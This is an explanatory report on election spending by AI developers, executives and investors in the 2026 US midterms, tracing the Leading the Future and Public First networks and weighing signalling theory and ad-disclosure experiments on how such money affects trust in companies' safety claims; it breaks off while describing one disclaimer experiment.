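# Election spending by AI developers and trust in their safety claims

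## Who paid, how much, and by what route

AI companies, their executives and their investors put tens of millions of dollars into campaigns for the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Most of the money went through two rival networks. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, seeks light regulation under one set of national rules. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Public First launched some months later to oppose it and seeks stronger safeguards. Its funders include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

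Some of these companies also tell the public what AI could do in the wrong hands and how careful they are with their own products, and most listeners cannot test these claims. So it matters whether people trust a company's safety claims less after it spends money on politics, and whether safety laws last once rival companies campaign over them. No study has measured either effect directly for AI. The available evidence comes from theory, experiments, polls, election results and the record of older industries, and using it requires knowing who gave what to whom.

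### What counts as a safety claim

A safety claim is a company's public statement about AI risk, whether a warning, an assurance or a policy claim. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of a political gift contains all three.

A warning is a statement that AI, or a kind of AI, could do serious harm. For example, Anthropic wrote that models like its Claude Mythos Preview could, in the wrong hands, threaten critical systems from hospitals to the energy grid. An assurance is a statement that a company's own product or practice is safe. Anthropic added that it had released this model only to a limited set of cyber defenders, so that they could fix weaknesses before anyone exploited them. A policy claim is a statement that a given law would or would not make people safer. Anthropic argued that transparency rules alone are insufficient and that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims,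 impose penalties and, in the worst cases, block a model.

On the other side, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, argued that a national framework can protect people while fostering innovation, and that this is very hard to do state by state (Jenkins, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026).

Credibility is how far a listener changes a belief because a particular speaker said so, while trust is a listener's general expectation that a company is honest and competent. Someone who trusts Anthropic may not change their mind at all after hearing its warning, because they already believed it. A listener may also distrust every AI company and still be persuaded when one asks for a law that would bind it.

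### How a dollar becomes an advertisement

Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million on February 11, 2026 to Leading the Future, a super PAC. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees federal campaign money, so the date and amount are public.

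Leading the Future mostly leaves ad buying to others. It passes money to two sister super PACs, Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republican ones. In June 2026, Think Big (2026) reported paying a contractor, Lantern Production Consultants, $257,785 for digital work. The contractor's address is a rented mailbox in Nevada. The public record does not show who made or placed the ads.

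Such a payment is an independent expenditure, meaning spending on a message that expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified federal candidate and is not coordinated with any campaign. The watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) sets out this legal definition in a complaint to the FEC. The person filing the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* certifies under penalty of perjury that no candidate cooperated in the spending or asked for it.

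Money on the Public First side first passes through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), which is a US nonprofit that may do some political work and need not publish its donors. Critics use the term "dark money" for election spending that reaches voters through such groups without a disclosed source. Public First Action gives money to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and a bipartisan one also called Public First. Their reports name the nonprofit as the donor but don't show who gave it the money. The PACs' own spending is easier to trace. In June, Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed $421,789 for television and digital ads through the consultancy Bryson Gillette in the race of Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had sponsored an AI safety law.

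Leading the Future's big donors are public but its contractors are not, while Public First's contractors are public but most of its donors are not. Leading the Future is also a little less transparent than this comparison suggests, because its own 501(c)(4), Build American AI, runs issue campaigns on an undisclosed budget.

The ads seldom reveal what the money is for. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for fighting back against MAGA, Donald Trump's movement, while American Mission praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. Public First's two partisan arms worked the same way in Texas. None of these ads mentions AI. Viewers would hardly know that an AI company's president or investor was involved, so if the spending changes what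 people think of the companies, it must do so mainly through news coverage.

### The Delaware companies

The Campaign Legal Center's May 2026 complaint centres on two contractors, Lantern and Summit Ridge Media Group. Both registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither has a website or any visible client outside the network. By the time of the complaint, Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending to Lantern, and American Mission had paid 94.4% to Summit Ridge, for everything from polling and text messages to television ads and bank fees.

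The complaint alleges hidden payees, not hidden donors. Federal law requires a committee to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a committee does not have to name its vendor's suppliers if the vendor is a separate business, bargains at arm's length and expects to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail these tests and merely pass the money on.

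The sum at issue was about $10.5 million in May and had passed $30 million by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by the news site The Intercept. The components, $17.4 million through Summit Ridge and $21.3 million through Lantern, add up to nearly $39 million. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal, and nobody has established that it broke the law. The legal question is less settled than the complaint suggests. According to a footnote in the complaint itself, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar case in 2022 because they thought only a mere conduit triggers the duty. A ruling is not close, because the FEC lacks the quorum to act.

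### Companies, executives, investors

Safety claims come from companies, so it matters how near each gift stands to the company that makes the claims.

The most direct route is for a company to spend its own money. Jenkins reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was ready to spend $65 million on state-level candidates who favour AI. Meta also joined Google in California Leads, a $10 million committee for California's legislative races. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists two Meta committees, with $45 million and $20 million, as still dormant on June 22, and only $1.9 million as spent, through committees for Texas and Illinois. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, gave Leading the Future $100,000. OpenAI itself is not among the named donors to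 Leading the Future.

OpenAI's link to the network is its president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million on September 12, 2025, and a planned second gift never arrived. On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million directly to the Public First super PAC in May 2026. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in technology writer Molly White's money tracker, counts $3.15 million to that committee from people at Anthropic, including $999,900 from an engineer, Peter Lofgren. Transformer's *Public First*, from a rival tracker by a publication on AI politics, also lists $250,000 from a Google DeepMind employee and $5,000 from an OpenAI employee. Since OpenAI's president and one of its employees gave to opposite sides, it seems fair not to read any personal gift as the company's position.

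Investors, who are furthest from the safety claims, gave Leading the Future about two-thirds of its money. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and the same again in February 2026, for a total of $50 million. Many accounts give a larger figure for the network. Koltai and the Campaign Legal Center both count about $125 million from the Brockmans, the firm and its founders. In the complaint, that total includes $25 million from each founder and another $50 million from their firm. But Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the lead committee's receipts at $75.1 million, which is exactly the founders' $50 million, the Brockmans' $25 million and Perplexity's $100,000. The firm's $50 million is almost certainly the founders' $50 million counted again.

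That money can be classified as either personal or corporate. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* lists it under corporate giving by "Big Tech / AI".

The networks claim to have raised more than their filings show. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but The Texas Tribune (2026) found a little over $50 million in its reports for that year. By April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Pledges or money in Build American AI may explain the gap, but no public document shows whether they do. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, and outsiders cannot check that figure either.

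Meta's $65 million, Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million, Anthropic's $40 million and the Brockmans' $25 million add up to $180 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a similar total, "over $180 million", for all giving by AI developers, executives and investors to such groups.

### What Anthropic's restriction does

Anthropic says that both of its gifts support only Public First Action's public education and policy work. The nonprofit may not spend the money to "influence the election" of anyone running for office, at any level of government. A spokesman for the group confirmed to CNBC that this limit applies to the first gift (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026).

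Under the restriction, none of Anthropic's corporate money may go to Jobs and Democracy PAC or to ads that ask for a vote. The numbers are consistent with the nonprofit keeping its promise. If it had raised $80 million by June, about $60 million of that came from other donors, which was more than enough to cover the roughly $24.3 million it had passed to its three super PACs by September 30.

The restriction cannot prevent the gift from indirectly helping the election work. If Public First Action would have run its education programme anyway, each restricted dollar frees an unrestricted one for campaigns, but if the programme exists only because Anthropic paid for it, the gift frees no money. Telling which is true would require the nonprofit's internal budget, which it does not have to publish. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, the two former members of Congress who lead the nonprofit, also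 each lead one of its partisan super PACs.

The line between education and electioneering is also less clear than the wording suggests. An ad that thanks a congressman for his stand on AI, and never asks for a vote, falls outside the legal definition of an independent expenditure. Anthropic's phrase, "influence the election", is broader than that definition, though how much broader is open to interpretation. Jenkins reports that in July Public First Action announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress. Its Republican super PAC reported $7.9 million of independent expenditures over the whole cycle. Either much of the $15 million was never spent, or it paid for messages that independent expenditure reports do not cover.

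The restriction applies only to the company's donation. Between the two corporate gifts, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC with no such limit. Citation Needed describes the whole network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". By the nonprofit's own figures, that overstates Anthropic's share, which is a quarter ($20 million of $80 million) and stays below half even with the second gift. A voter who reads the description will still conclude that Anthropic pays for campaigns, without learning the terms of the gift.

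### The totals

The table gives federal money as of the start of December 2026. The Leading the Future column comes from Citation Needed. The Public First column is the total from three pages of Transformer's tracker (*Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and the page for the Public First super PAC), minus transfers among the three PACs to avoid double counting.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
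|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8M | $29.7M (to September 30) |
| Independent expenditures | $37.6M | $26.4M |
| For Democrats | $10.6M (28%) | $17.9M (68%) |
| Against Democrats | $8.2M (22%) | $0 |
| For Republicans | $18.8M (50%) | $7.0M (27%) |
| Against Republicans | $0 | $1.4M (5%) |

The $80.8 million total is probably too high. Leading the Future's named donors gave $75.9 million, and the other $5 million or so is listed as money raised by Think Big. But Transformer's *Think Big* shows almost no money coming to that committee from outside the network up to mid-October, except $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway. Most likely, a transfer between sister committees was counted as new money. About $24.3 million of Public First's $29.7 million came from the nonprofit, whose donors are not named in the super PACs' reports.

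"Independent expenditures" leave out staff, consultants and state races, which is why Leading the Future's federal spending and remaining cash add up to less than it raised. It raised about $76 million and put $37.6 million into federal races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts its remaining cash at just over $20 million. (Citation Needed's page gives the remaining cash as zero, which is inconsistent with the rest of that page.) The difference of about $18 million includes state-level work, such as support for Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida, to which the network pledged $5 million.

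Other published totals differ because they cover different committees, sources or dates. Stan cites $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, compared with $64 million for the two networks alone. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) reported $237 million raised and $54 million spent as early as June 12 because it covers 17 committees and uses tax filings as well as FEC data. In July, Citation Needed's *Networks* put spending at $24.7 million for Leading the Future and $20.8 million for Public First, so Leading the Future, the industry's network, did over a third of its federal spending after that, and Public First did much less.

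One New York race accounts for a good part of the party split between Leading the Future, which looks Republican, and Public First, which looks Democratic. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores in that race, and all $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent against Democrats went against him. Without that race, Public First's remaining $11.3 million includes $7.0 million for Republicans and under $3 million for Democrats, and Leading the Future's spending favors Republicans by nearly two to one. The industry's giving outside the networks favors Republicans more heavily. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* lists $42 million to Donald Trump, more than to any other candidate.

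### What each network says it wants

American Mission and Think Big describe themselves with the same sentence, changing only the party's name. Each says it backs candidates with "a pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" that keeps America the global leader, and opposes those without one. Josh Vlasto, co-leader of Leading the Future, told CNBC that the aim is a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". The network is modeled on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it.

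Public First Action says it "strongly supports the work of state and local legislatures" on AI and opposes federal attempts to freeze that work without adequate safeguards. Carson has described the political purpose by promising that no official who backs AI safeguards "will stand alone".

The dispute is mostly about preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Citation Needed likewise describes Leading the Future as working to prevent stricter rules, such as those on consumer protection and liability. Vlasto denies that the network opposes state laws and points to its support for New York's RAISE Act, the AI safety law that Bores sponsored. The network supported the act after the governor had negotiated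 weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties, and it still spent $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

Citation Needed reports that critics of Public First suspect Anthropic of pushing policies that would benefit its own business. The Campaign Legal Center criticizes both camps, arguing that a tiny group with a financial stake in the rules is drowning out everyone else.

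The two networks' platforms differ less than their ads against each other suggest. CNBC found that both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, and Carson calls preemption natural if Washington first adopts a comprehensive federal approach. The networks have also bought ads for the same candidates. In June, American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) showed $220,617 for Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma, and Public First's Republican arm spent $808,341 on him. In Florida, Leading the Future backed Donalds for governor, while Public First ran ads praising him for apparently opposing preemption, the policy at the centre of Leading the Future's programme.

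## What theory says a listener should infer from political money

A voter who learns that an AI company has funded political campaigns, and then hears it warn about AI, could take the spending as a sign that the company believes the warning. The voter could also decide that the warning is meant to win rules that suit the company. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the early 1980s. Their models don't settle which reading is right, but they show what a listener would need to know to choose.

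### Talk that costs nothing

The usual starting point is the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends the receiver a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Messages are free and lying carries no penalty. The receiver cannot check the message but knows how far the two parties' interests differ. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

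Wolitzky (2024) works through the textbook case in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. The risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants a response equal to the risk, while the sender wants one that is higher by a fixed amount, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted.

If the bias is 0.1, the receiver can't trust exact figures, because a sender who knew that the risk was 0.3 would report 0.4 if the receiver believed them. But the sender can credibly say "low" for anything under 0.3 and "high" for anything over it, and the receiver responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who knows that the risk is exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so a sender who knows of a lower risk gains nothing by saying "high". A bias of 0.05 allows three categories,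 while a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the receiver learns nothing.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the same logic with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If she would be happiest in the job that fits her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says. Farrell and Rabin think that people who hear a claim start from its ordinary meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" A company resembles Sally in the first case if it wants the public alarmed only when the danger is real, and in the second if it gains from alarm either way. The public does not know which kind of company is talking, and the company's political spending is a clue.

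*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, describes a range from cheap talk to claims that a speaker may withhold but cannot falsify. A warning about what future models might do is close to cheap talk, because nobody can check it yet. An assurance about a product already on sale is further from cheap talk if outsiders can test the product. So political money should affect belief in warnings more than belief in assurances that outsiders have tested.

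### Money as a signal

In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Austen-Smith and Banks (2000) let the sender publicly burn money as well as talk. Burning money achieves nothing in itself, but the amount burned can inform the receiver, because a sender will only burn so much to be believed.

*Money talks?* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) uses the same squared losses as Wolitzky's model. In the equilibrium where the money burned fully reveals the risk, a sender with bias *b* who knows that the risk is *t* burns 2*bt*. A sender who overstates the risk by a small amount *d* gets a stronger response from the receiver, worth about 2*bd* to the sender. But the sender must also burn 2*bd* more to be believed, which cancels the gain.

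Other outcomes are just as consistent with rational behaviour. If receivers ignore burned money, senders have no reason to burn any, so receivers lose nothing by ignoring it. The model allows any outcome from total silence to full disclosure and doesn't predict which will occur.

Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found errors in the original proofs and narrowed the result. Burned money can convey information by itself, but except in rare cases it cannot make words credible where they would be worthless without it. Kartik also proved that when the sender has little money to burn, the outcome stays close to what words alone would achieve. A listener can therefore learn much from an AI company's political gift only if the gift is large relative to the company's stake in being believed.

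De Haan and colleagues also tested the idea in a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam. Senders saw a number between 0 and 10, sent a message about it and could also burn money. They relied mostly on their messages, which were more truthful than the standard model predicts, perhaps because people dislike lying. When the two sides' interests moved further apart and messages alone began to fail, senders with high numbers started to burn money. They burned much less than full disclosure would require, yet receivers believed them more. The receivers knew exactly how far the senders' interests differed from their own, whereas voters don't know this about an AI company.

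Campaign money also differs from burned money because it buys something. If a $20 million gift helps elect legislators who pass a law worth $100 million to the company that gave it, the gift is an investment, and the company would make it just as readily if it didn't believe its own safety claims. Only the part of a gift that the company does not expect to get back can signal conviction. Any such signal reaches only people who follow news about the money.

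### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a listener might combine a company's warning about an AI risk with news of political spending. The listener thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the risk is serious and a 0.7 probability that the company is sincere. A sincere company warns with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.1 if it is not. A strategic company, which gains from alarm whether or not the risk is serious, warns with probability 0.8 in either case.

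If the risk is serious, the chance of a warning is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87. If it is not, the chance is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a warning raises the listener's belief that the risk is serious from 0.5 to 0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 0.31), or about 0.74. The company's credibility is the size of that rise.

Now the listener learns that the company has spent money on politics. Suppose strategic companies do this with probability 0.6 and sincere ones with probability 0.3. The belief in sincerity falls to 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.18), about 0.54, and the same warning now raises belief in its claim from 0.5 to only 0.67. If instead sincere companies spend with probability 0.5 and strategic ones with probability 0.2, the spending raises belief in sincerity and makes the warning more persuasive.

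| What the listener knows and assumes | Belief that the company is sincere | Belief that the risk is serious, after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Spending, likelier from strategic companies | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Spending, likelier from sincere companies | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The inference depends on the ratio between the probability that a sincere company would spend and the probability that a strategic one would. If the two are equally likely to spend, the spending should not change a listener's trust. Theory alone does not give this ratio, so it cannot show whether spending should raise or lower trust. The ratio should also be closer to one when the donor has weaker ties to the company, so a donation from an investor or a single engineer is weak evidence about whether the company means what it says.

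The example also shows what is wrong with the common argument that fear of AI is unfounded because companies profit from it. If the listener becomes certain that the company is strategic, its warning gives them no information, because the company would warn whether or not there was danger. Their belief therefore stays at 0.5. To lower it, they would need reason to think that the company warns *more* when there is no danger, which would be odd for a profit-seeking company. The listener has good reason to look for other evidence on the risk, but the company's self-interest is a poor reason to dismiss it.

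The example simplifies by sorting companies into two kinds, though a real company may employ worried scientists and answer to investors who like the rules those scientists want. It also treats the decision to spend as unrelated to whether the risk is real, which becomes a problem when a company spends money to stop a rule.

### When a rule costs the company that pays for it

Defenders of a company that funds campaigns for stricter AI laws can argue that sincere companies are more likely to spend this way, because a strategic company would be unlikely to pay to be regulated. Whether that is true depends on the law being proposed.

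Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave the classic reason for doubt in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In his example, Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays because they want people to drink less, and bootleggers support them because they want their legal competitors closed. Both get what they want, and the public hears mainly from the Baptists. Yandle argued more generally that industries want protection from competition, and that a well-designed regulation can provide it while appearing to serve only the public.

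The Baptists make the campaign respectable, and there is some evidence that this matters. McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019) argue in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking* that groups risk a backlash if the public catches them seeking private gain, and that a moral argument lowers this risk. If so, money should influence social regulation, where moral arguments come easily, more than economic regulation. The paper finds that pattern in data on US regulations matched with campaign contributions.

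A listener can recognize a bootlegger's rule by its details. Yandle (1999), in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, pointed out that bootleggers would never support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because they want to limit competition, not consumption. Signs of a bootlegger's influence include tougher standards for new plants than for old ones, grandfather clauses (which exempt existing businesses) and rules that demand a particular technology. The Clean Air Act of 1977, for instance, required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even one burning clean coal. That pleased eastern producers of dirty coal because it removed their western rivals' advantage.

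A payer may profit even from a rule that constrains it. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with rules protecting the northern spotted owl. The same protection closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging and drove up the price of lumber. Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter profit rose 81%, to $86.6 million. So a listener has to ask whether a rule costs the payer more than it costs competitors.

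For AI, this reasoning gives different answers for different parts of the same policy programme. A law that makes developers publish safety reports costs little for a company that already publishes them and more for a rival that does not. Fixed compliance costs weigh most on small developers, unless the law exempts them. Anthropic also says it wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models. That power looks more burdensome for Anthropic than a reporting law, because a company with some of the strongest models would be among the first to face it. Even so, it could help Anthropic if its models passed and a competitor's failed. On balance, support for outside checks and blocking powers is better evidence of sincerity than support for transparency alone. Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it bends rules to its own benefit, need to show which provisions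 would hurt rivals more. Philip Morris's support for tobacco regulation also raised the question of whether the rules would hurt its rivals more.

Yandle noticed in 1999 that the two roles had begun to merge. During the debate over the Kyoto climate treaty, corn growers defended their ethanol subsidy as a climate measure, so the group that profited was also making the moral argument. An AI company that warns of AI's dangers and stands to gain from the proposed remedy is in a similar position, and Yandle's contributor page at *Reason* lists an article that describes AI regulation as a "Baptists and bootleggers" problem. The label describes who supports a rule. It does not settle whether an AI safety law would make people safer, just as it did not settle whether Sunday closing laws reduced drunkenness.

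The theory is more encouraging about how long a law survives. Yandle argues that social regulation lasts when both Baptists and bootleggers want it, partly because the Baptists watch over its enforcement and partly because a hard-won political bargain is difficult to undo. A company's money might therefore help a safety law survive even while it makes the company's warnings less convincing. But the company's support can lapse. Yandle's example is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, which eventually found that the rules protecting it also kept it out of newer, more profitable fields that its own inventions had helped create. AI changes faster than telephones did, so a company that welcomes a rule may soon find it a nuisance.

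### Paying against rules while giving assurances

The same test applies to a company that pays to prevent or weaken rules while telling the public that its products are safe. Such a payment is not a costly signal, because success saves the payer money. A company could make its assurances costly by accepting outside inspection or legal liability for harm its products cause, but campaigning against those duties makes the assurances less costly.

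Spending against rules may also be evidence about safety. Strict rules would cost a company more if its product were unsafe, so such a company has more reason to fight them. Take the same invented numbers, with "the product is safe" in place of "the risk is serious". An assurance raises the listener's belief from 0.5 to 0.74. If companies with unsafe products spend against rules with probability 0.6, and companies with safe products do so with probability 0.4, learning of the spending lowers that belief to 0.65.

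That inference is weaker than it looks, because companies with safe products also dislike paperwork and conflicting state laws. A single national standard, which Leading the Future says it wants, could appeal to a careful developer as much as to a careless one. If both are equally likely to pay, the payment is not evidence about safety. The inference also applies more directly to Meta, which spends company money, than to OpenAI, whose president donated personally.

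Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that companies spend on politics partly to show regulators that they would fight an unwelcome decision. In one equilibrium of their model, large donors comply less with the rules than small donors do, yet the regulator monitors them less. They found strong evidence for this prediction when they compared inspections at 63 privately operated US nuclear plants with the parent companies' political spending. If AI companies behave the same way, a big spender's safety assurances deserve less belief, because the company takes less care and regulators monitor it less. The parallel is loose, though, because nuclear plants had an established inspectorate with detailed rules and AI developers have nothing comparable.

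Gordon and Hafer also predict that companies with publicly visible problems cut their political spending, and they find qualified support for this. So a listener should not take a company's absence from donor lists as a sign of a clean record.

### The listener's own side

The discussion so far has assumed a listener with no political party. Real listeners usually have one, and two of them may draw different conclusions from the same donation. In the cheap talk model, a receiver can learn more from a sender with closer interests, and a shared party is a rough sign of shared interests.

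Suppose a company pays for Democratic candidates, and the public comes to see it as on that party's side (partisan alignment). A Democrat may think that sincere companies are more likely to make such a gift, and use the 0.5 and 0.2 from the worked example. A Republican may think that strategic companies are, and use the 0.3 and 0.6. After the same warning, the Democrat believes that the risk is serious with probability 0.81 and the Republican with probability 0.67. They would put the probability that the company is sincere at 0.85 and 0.54, so a poll about its sincerity would record a partisan gap. Both reasoned soundly from the same starting beliefs, and they differ only in their guess about what kind of company gives to Democrats. If listeners divide evenly between the two, the average belief in the risk is still 0.74, so a poll that reported only the average would not show the effect.

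Both AI networks spend money on candidates from both parties, which ought to weaken their association with either one. But few people know about all of the spending, and someone who had heard only of Public First's support for Alex Bores would take Public First for a Democratic group. Spending on both parties can also lead people to suspect that a network will support anyone who votes the way it wants.

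The wording of a warning can also make it seem partisan. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of Yandle's theory by an economist who had served in several administrations, found that the moral arguments that succeed can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. A company that chooses its argument to persuade the people in power may sound partisan to everyone else, even if it makes no political donations.

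Rival campaigns might, in principle, help listeners find the truth. Wolitzky's lecture notes describe a model with two senders who both know the facts. If their reports agree, the receiver believes them. If they disagree, the receiver does something both senders would hate, so both tell the truth. Wolitzky calls a key assumption of this model unrealistic, and the model fits elections badly because a voter faced with contradictory claims from Leading the Future and Public First has no way to punish both and usually chooses between two candidates.

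### Money the listener cannot see

A listener can adjust for a payment only after learning of it. The best evidence on what happens when listeners don't know about a payment comes from US federal rulemaking, where agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them. Both companies and nonprofits comment, and officials may treat the nonprofits as a check on the companies.

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched comments on proposed rules from 2003 to 2016 with grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it a grant in the preceding year. The study compared the same company and nonprofit over time, so a long-standing shared interest cannot explain the increase. Grantees' comments also resembled their donor's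 more than other nonprofits' comments did, most of all in the year after a grant. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comments.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the nonprofits may be selling their opinions. In one of their cases, a dentists' association that had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay called the evidence "unclear" after receiving $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation. The second is that the company may fund groups that already agree with it when their agreement is useful. This explanation reflects better on the nonprofits, but the regulator may still go wrong, because the company chose which groups to help to be heard. Marquis, a scholar quoted in Schoenberger's article about the study, thinks regulators probably take these nonprofits for independent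 voices.

In the worked example, one warning raises a listener's belief from 0.5 to 0.74, and a second, independent warning raises it to 0.89. If the second speaker is a nonprofit that merely repeats its donor, the belief should stay at 0.74, so a listener who assumes the nonprofit is independent ends up 0.15 too high. Suspicion also does harm. A listener who thinks there is an even chance that the nonprofit is repeating its donor should stop at 0.80, so a truly independent group loses more than half of its influence because other groups might be taking money.

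Companies understand that hiding their involvement can make a message more credible. In a leaked email about grantees who would defend Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive wrote that the company should stay in the background "so as not to harm the credibility of the information".

The study covers only foundation grants, not direct gifts by companies or large gifts by executives, because the researchers could not trace those gifts. The researchers suspect that companies use those channels for the influence they most want to hide. Gifts to Public First Action and Build American AI can be just as hard to trace, unless the donor announces them, as Anthropic did.

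## Experiments on telling voters who paid

The Monsanto executive who wanted the company kept in the background was guessing how people react to a message when they know who is behind it. Political scientists have tested this with campaign ads. In a typical experiment, everyone watches the same ad, the researchers vary only what viewers learn about the sponsor, and viewers then rate the candidates. The results apply fairly well to the ads that the AI networks buy, but much less well to the safety claims that AI companies make under their own names.

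### The advantage of an unknown sponsor

A candidate who attacks an opponent often loses some support too, because viewers dislike the attack. In *Ads and Editorials*, Lesenyie (2024) credits Brooks and Murov (2012), among others, with showing this backlash. When an outside group runs the same ad, the candidate who benefits presumably escapes much of the blame. Lesenyie reviews the experiments and finds that ads persuade more when they name an unknown political committee as the sponsor than when they name a candidate.

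The review also describes an experiment by Weber, Dunaway and Johnson (2012), in which viewers saw equivalent ads signed by a candidate, by the National Rifle Association (NRA) or by an invented group, Citizens for a Safer America. Even among people who liked the NRA, the invented group was as persuasive as the real one. Viewers found the unknown sponsor more credible, which accounted for much of its advantage.

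The AI networks' ads resemble this set-up, since few voters recognise the groups' names. The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 airing its ad for Chris Gober, a Republican in a Texas congressional primary. The ad's only reference to technology was a line about investing in it to "defeat China".

### What naming the donors does

Dowling and Wichowsky, in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), used a real attack ad that American Crossroads, a Republican super PAC, had made against the Democrat Robin Carnahan in Missouri's 2010 Senate race. According to Raw Story (2013), 1,213 people watched the ad, and some of them then learned about the group's money in one of several ways. A plain list of the top five donors and their amounts made the ad less effective, and an article reporting that the group kept its donors secret weakened it more. A news article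 that named the top donors had no apparent effect.

If the Missouri result holds, a news story about Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future would do little to weaken the network's ads, while a story about undisclosed donors could weaken ads more. That would hurt Public First more, because it discloses less about its donors. These predictions are based on one experiment with one ad, and the article that named donors may have had little effect only because people skimmed it.

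Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, showed people a fictional attack ad and varied whether a candidate or an unknown group sponsored it, whether the group was funded by small or large donations, and whether viewers learned about the donors from a news report or a notice in the ad. The group's ad was more effective than the candidate's, but the two worked equally well once viewers knew about the donors.

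Groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones. This is surprising, because the political scientist Landgrave told the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) that people accept donations of $5 or $10 but object to massive corporate ones. The most likely explanation is that any notice about donors, large or small, reminds viewers that an outside group is paying to influence them, so they discount the ad. Another possibility is that viewers had already given the unknown group the benefit of the doubt, so good news about its donors made no difference. Either way, a campaign for AI safeguards should not expect its ads to persuade more people just because small donors paid for them.

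The wording of the notice also matters. In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) recruited 2,020 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about an invented state senate race between Mike Erickson, the incumbent, and James Cook. They then watched a professionally made ad that accused Erickson of, among other things, voting to raise his own pay. Each participant saw one of five versions. The first ended with the usual legal notice from a group called USA Forward, and the second added an admission that the group does not disclose its donors. The third listed top donors, such as "Ted Clayton ($3 million)" and "the MFG Corporation ($2.7 million)". In the fourth, Cook signed the ad himself, and the fifth had no notice.

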